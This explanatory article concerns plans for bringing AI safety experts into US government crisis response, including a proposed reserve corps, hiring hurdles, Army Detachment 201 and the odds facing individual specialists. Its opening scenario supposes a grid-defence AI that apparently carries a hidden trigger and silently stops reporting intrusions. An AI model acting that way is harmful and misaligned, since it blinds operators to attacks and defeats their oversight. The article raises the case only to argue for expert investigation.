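The power grid scenario shows why officials would need help. Grid operators notice small, unexplained changes in the flow of electricity, but their defensive AI reports nothing wrong. It has also stopped flagging a kind of intrusion attempt it used to catch. A hostile country has just invaded an American ally, so the operators suspect sabotage. Leaving the system on may help the attackers, but turning it off would remove the operators' best means of detecting attacks across the grid. The experts would examine the system for a hidden trigger and check whether other infrastructure had the same problem, while the operators and the government decided what to do.

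The work is technical in all seven cases, and O'Brien and colleagues say that most of it involves solving specific problems rather than making policy. Their plan could therefore give hundreds of specialists useful work and contact with senior officials, but it would not give many of them senior roles.

### What slows hiring down

The paper identifies the three fastest legal ways to hire people for short periods. Even these have usually taken three to six months.

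Agencies can borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but not from AI companies. They can also appoint experts and consultants from anywhere, but may not give them work that regular employees already do, which could be a problem for an agency that already tests models and needs more people to do it. A third option is Schedule A, a group of exceptions to competitive hiring. One of them covers any critical need but limits each person to 60 days of service a year.

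Conflicts of interest are another obstacle. Many AI researchers own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. Special government employees may keep their company salaries while they serve, but they cannot work on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver.

Agencies would also struggle to choose and recruit people. Their recruiters often know little about AI, and some excellent researchers have no advanced degree. Several agencies might compete for the same few candidates. Companies would be most reluctant to lend their best people when their own systems were under attack.

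### A reserve of experts

The report recommends that agencies list the AI security experts they already have, improve their ability to recruit more, and speed up clearances. It also recommends that they sign contracts with outside organisations before a crisis, because orders under an existing contract take weeks, while choosing a new supplier can take up to two years. Its recommendation for Congress is to create a special hiring power for AI experts or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies.

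The most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would get clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs, and serve as special government employees when called. They would train with federal agencies perhaps twice a year, possibly around the big AI conferences that many of them already attend. Under the proposal, a "National AI Incident Coordinator" might run the office in charge. This senior role would probably suit an AI safety specialist better than any other in the plan, although a president could just as easily give it to an emergency manager.

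They considered four homes for the corps. The White House has prestige, but a new president might abolish the programme. The Energy Department has many scientists but does not specialise in emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security specialises in them, but researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it. NIST, which houses CAISI, understands the technology but has little money and no experience of running a crisis response.

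The idea also has support on the political right. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to create a part-time reserve for the US Tech Force and a special authority for hiring "Highly Qualified AI Experts". For emergencies that cross borders, Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes.

### Detachment 201

The US Army has already made four technology executives lieutenant colonels. In June 2025, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, joined a new part-time reserve unit called Detachment 201. None had a military background, and they were to receive two weeks of training.

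Most officers take well over a decade to reach lieutenant colonel, so the four executives took a shortcut, but not to a very senior post. According to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), lieutenant colonel is often the lowest rank that gets someone into a meeting at the Pentagon. An Army spokesman said the four were "not senior decision-makers". They were already eminent, and they gained access as advisers.

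A year later the Army added three more executives, from Cloudflare, Sutter Hill Ventures and Reddit. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with influencing work on munitions supplies, autonomous systems and defences against drones, but gives few details. The Army had also cut the time needed to bring in such officers from more than 18 months to about six, which is impressive but still too slow for someone first approached in an emergency. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reported that the Navy intended to copy the idea.

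Conflicts of interest caused trouble from the start. Nearly all of the about two dozen officials and analysts who spoke to Military.com in 2025 strongly supported using civilian talent but had concerns about how the Army had introduced the unit. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all had military business, and the officers were not going to recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon.

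By June 2026 the Army had stricter rules, or at least explained them better. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said the officers must stay out of anything affecting their finances, disclose their holdings confidentially and have a lawyer review each task. The law also bars them from choosing suppliers.

These safeguards can keep reservists from working on the subject they know best. The Army's chief technology officer said that Sankar could not work on any AI programme as a reservist, but had been very helpful on managing talent. A reserve of AI safety specialists from the leading companies could easily have the same problem.

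### Would anyone call a reserve?

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost about $1 million. Training, pay and a permanent office would cost more, but the government could not afford to employ hundreds of such people full-time at close to company salaries.

O'Brien and colleagues play down conflicts of interest because reservists would serve briefly and do technical work. This is only partly convincing, because the answer to a technical question, such as whether a particular company's model helped to cause an attack, could be worth billions of dollars to that company or its rivals. The authors point out that a company involved in a crisis would benefit from joining the government's response. They suggest keeping some experts away from certain information and decisions, which would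 help but would also make those experts less useful.

The most serious doubt is whether a government would maintain a reserve and then use it. Congress approved the State Department's Civilian Response Corps, but the corps's outside reserve went unfunded. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and some of them soon left. In an emergency, officials might also prefer organisations such as MITRE and RAND, whose staff often have clearances and know how the government works. And a president who distrusted a reservist's employer could decide not to call that person up.

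Some people would rather strengthen the permanent staff. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its own expertise immediately. Permanent staff would already be in place when a crisis began, and they could judge the quality of outsiders' advice.

### What specialists are told to do

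Some AI policy advocates compare the present to the weeks before COVID-19 dominated politics in 2020. They urge each AI safety organisation to write a detailed checklist for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. They argue that policymakers will have no time to think once a crisis starts and will use ideas and people they already know, so organisations should get to know congressional and White House staff well beforehand. The main danger is acting too soon, because a false alarm would damage the whole field's reputation.

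Others in the field think the time to act has already come, or expect a much bigger opportunity than any so far. The crash of 1929, for comparison, came more than three years before the New Deal. If an AI crisis followed a similar timeline, a plan that still made sense years later, perhaps under a different president, would be more useful than one for the first week.

The blogger gabsherm makes a similar case with more historical evidence in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, arguing that laws passed after a crisis consist almost entirely of proposals that someone had already written. For example, a cybersecurity commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the discovery of the SolarWinds hack in 2020. The government carried out about 80% of them over the next five years, and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on them. The other examples are the bank rescue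 of 2008 and the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001.

The claim is slightly overstated, since the Treasury changed its main plan for the bank rescue within two weeks of getting the money. gabsherm also acknowledges that all three laws came out of relationships inside government. These cases therefore support preparing proposals, but they provide little evidence on whether outsiders can get theirs adopted, and less on whether the authors get jobs.

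In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends drafting regulations now that could pass only after political interest rises. She also suggests helping governments prepare for AI emergencies, since they have good reason to prepare whatever they think of the more extreme risks. She thinks these efforts, together with making a better public case for AI safety, would be "a long shot for any one individual or organisation" but achievable for many working together.

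*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, proposes "emergency teams" of AI experts whom the government could borrow at short notice, for example under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Vaintrob mainly worries that agencies will adopt AI too slowly and then rush to install it during a crisis, with too little testing. The teams would help agencies install it more safely.

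AI safety organisations can also hire people the government already knows. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), the institute's director, Isaac Harris, had served in the Navy for 23 years and advised the defence secretary on China and technology. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, had been acting commerce secretary.

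An AI researcher would need decades to acquire an experienced leader's skills, while the leader can ask researchers about the technology. A similar combination of experienced leadership and expert advice worked for Kate Bingham's vaccine taskforce. This arrangement may well be the quickest way for the field to gain influence, but it does little for a young specialist who hopes to be appointed.

### The odds for one person

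Some hypothetical numbers show how poor those odds could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major AI crisis, and a 40% chance that such a crisis creates ten senior posts suitable for AI safety specialists. The chance that the posts exist is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If 200 equally well-placed candidates compete for them, each has a 5% chance of getting one if the posts exist, and a 1% chance overall. If sitting officials take half the posts, the overall chance falls to 0.5%.

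Some candidates are better placed than others. If 20 of the 200 already know the people making the appointments and get eight of the ten posts, each of them has an 8% chance, and the other 180 have about 0.2% each. There could also be many more than 200 candidates. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* gives some idea of the interest in AI safety policy work, though most of those applicants would not be ready for a senior post.

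The same numbers look better for the field as a whole. On average it would get two posts, or one if officials took half. If all 200 candidates spent a year preparing, each post would take 100 to 200 years of work. That could still be worthwhile if one good decision in a crisis prevented enormous harm. The field would also benefit if an official used its plans, though the person who wrote them might get no post. Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, for example, proposed a homeland security department that someone else ended up running.

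It therefore makes sense for the field to pay a few people to draft proposals and run exercises, and for most specialists to choose preparation that would be useful anyway. People who can test models, find security flaws, or manage a project that combines AI with cybersecurity or biology can get work in companies, research groups and government agencies without a crisis. Learning how agencies buy things and make decisions, ideally by working in one, is useful in any policy career.

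Other kinds of preparation lose their value faster. A patron may leave office, and a plan written for one model or one president can soon be out of date. A contractor who has not used a security clearance for more than two years needs a new one.
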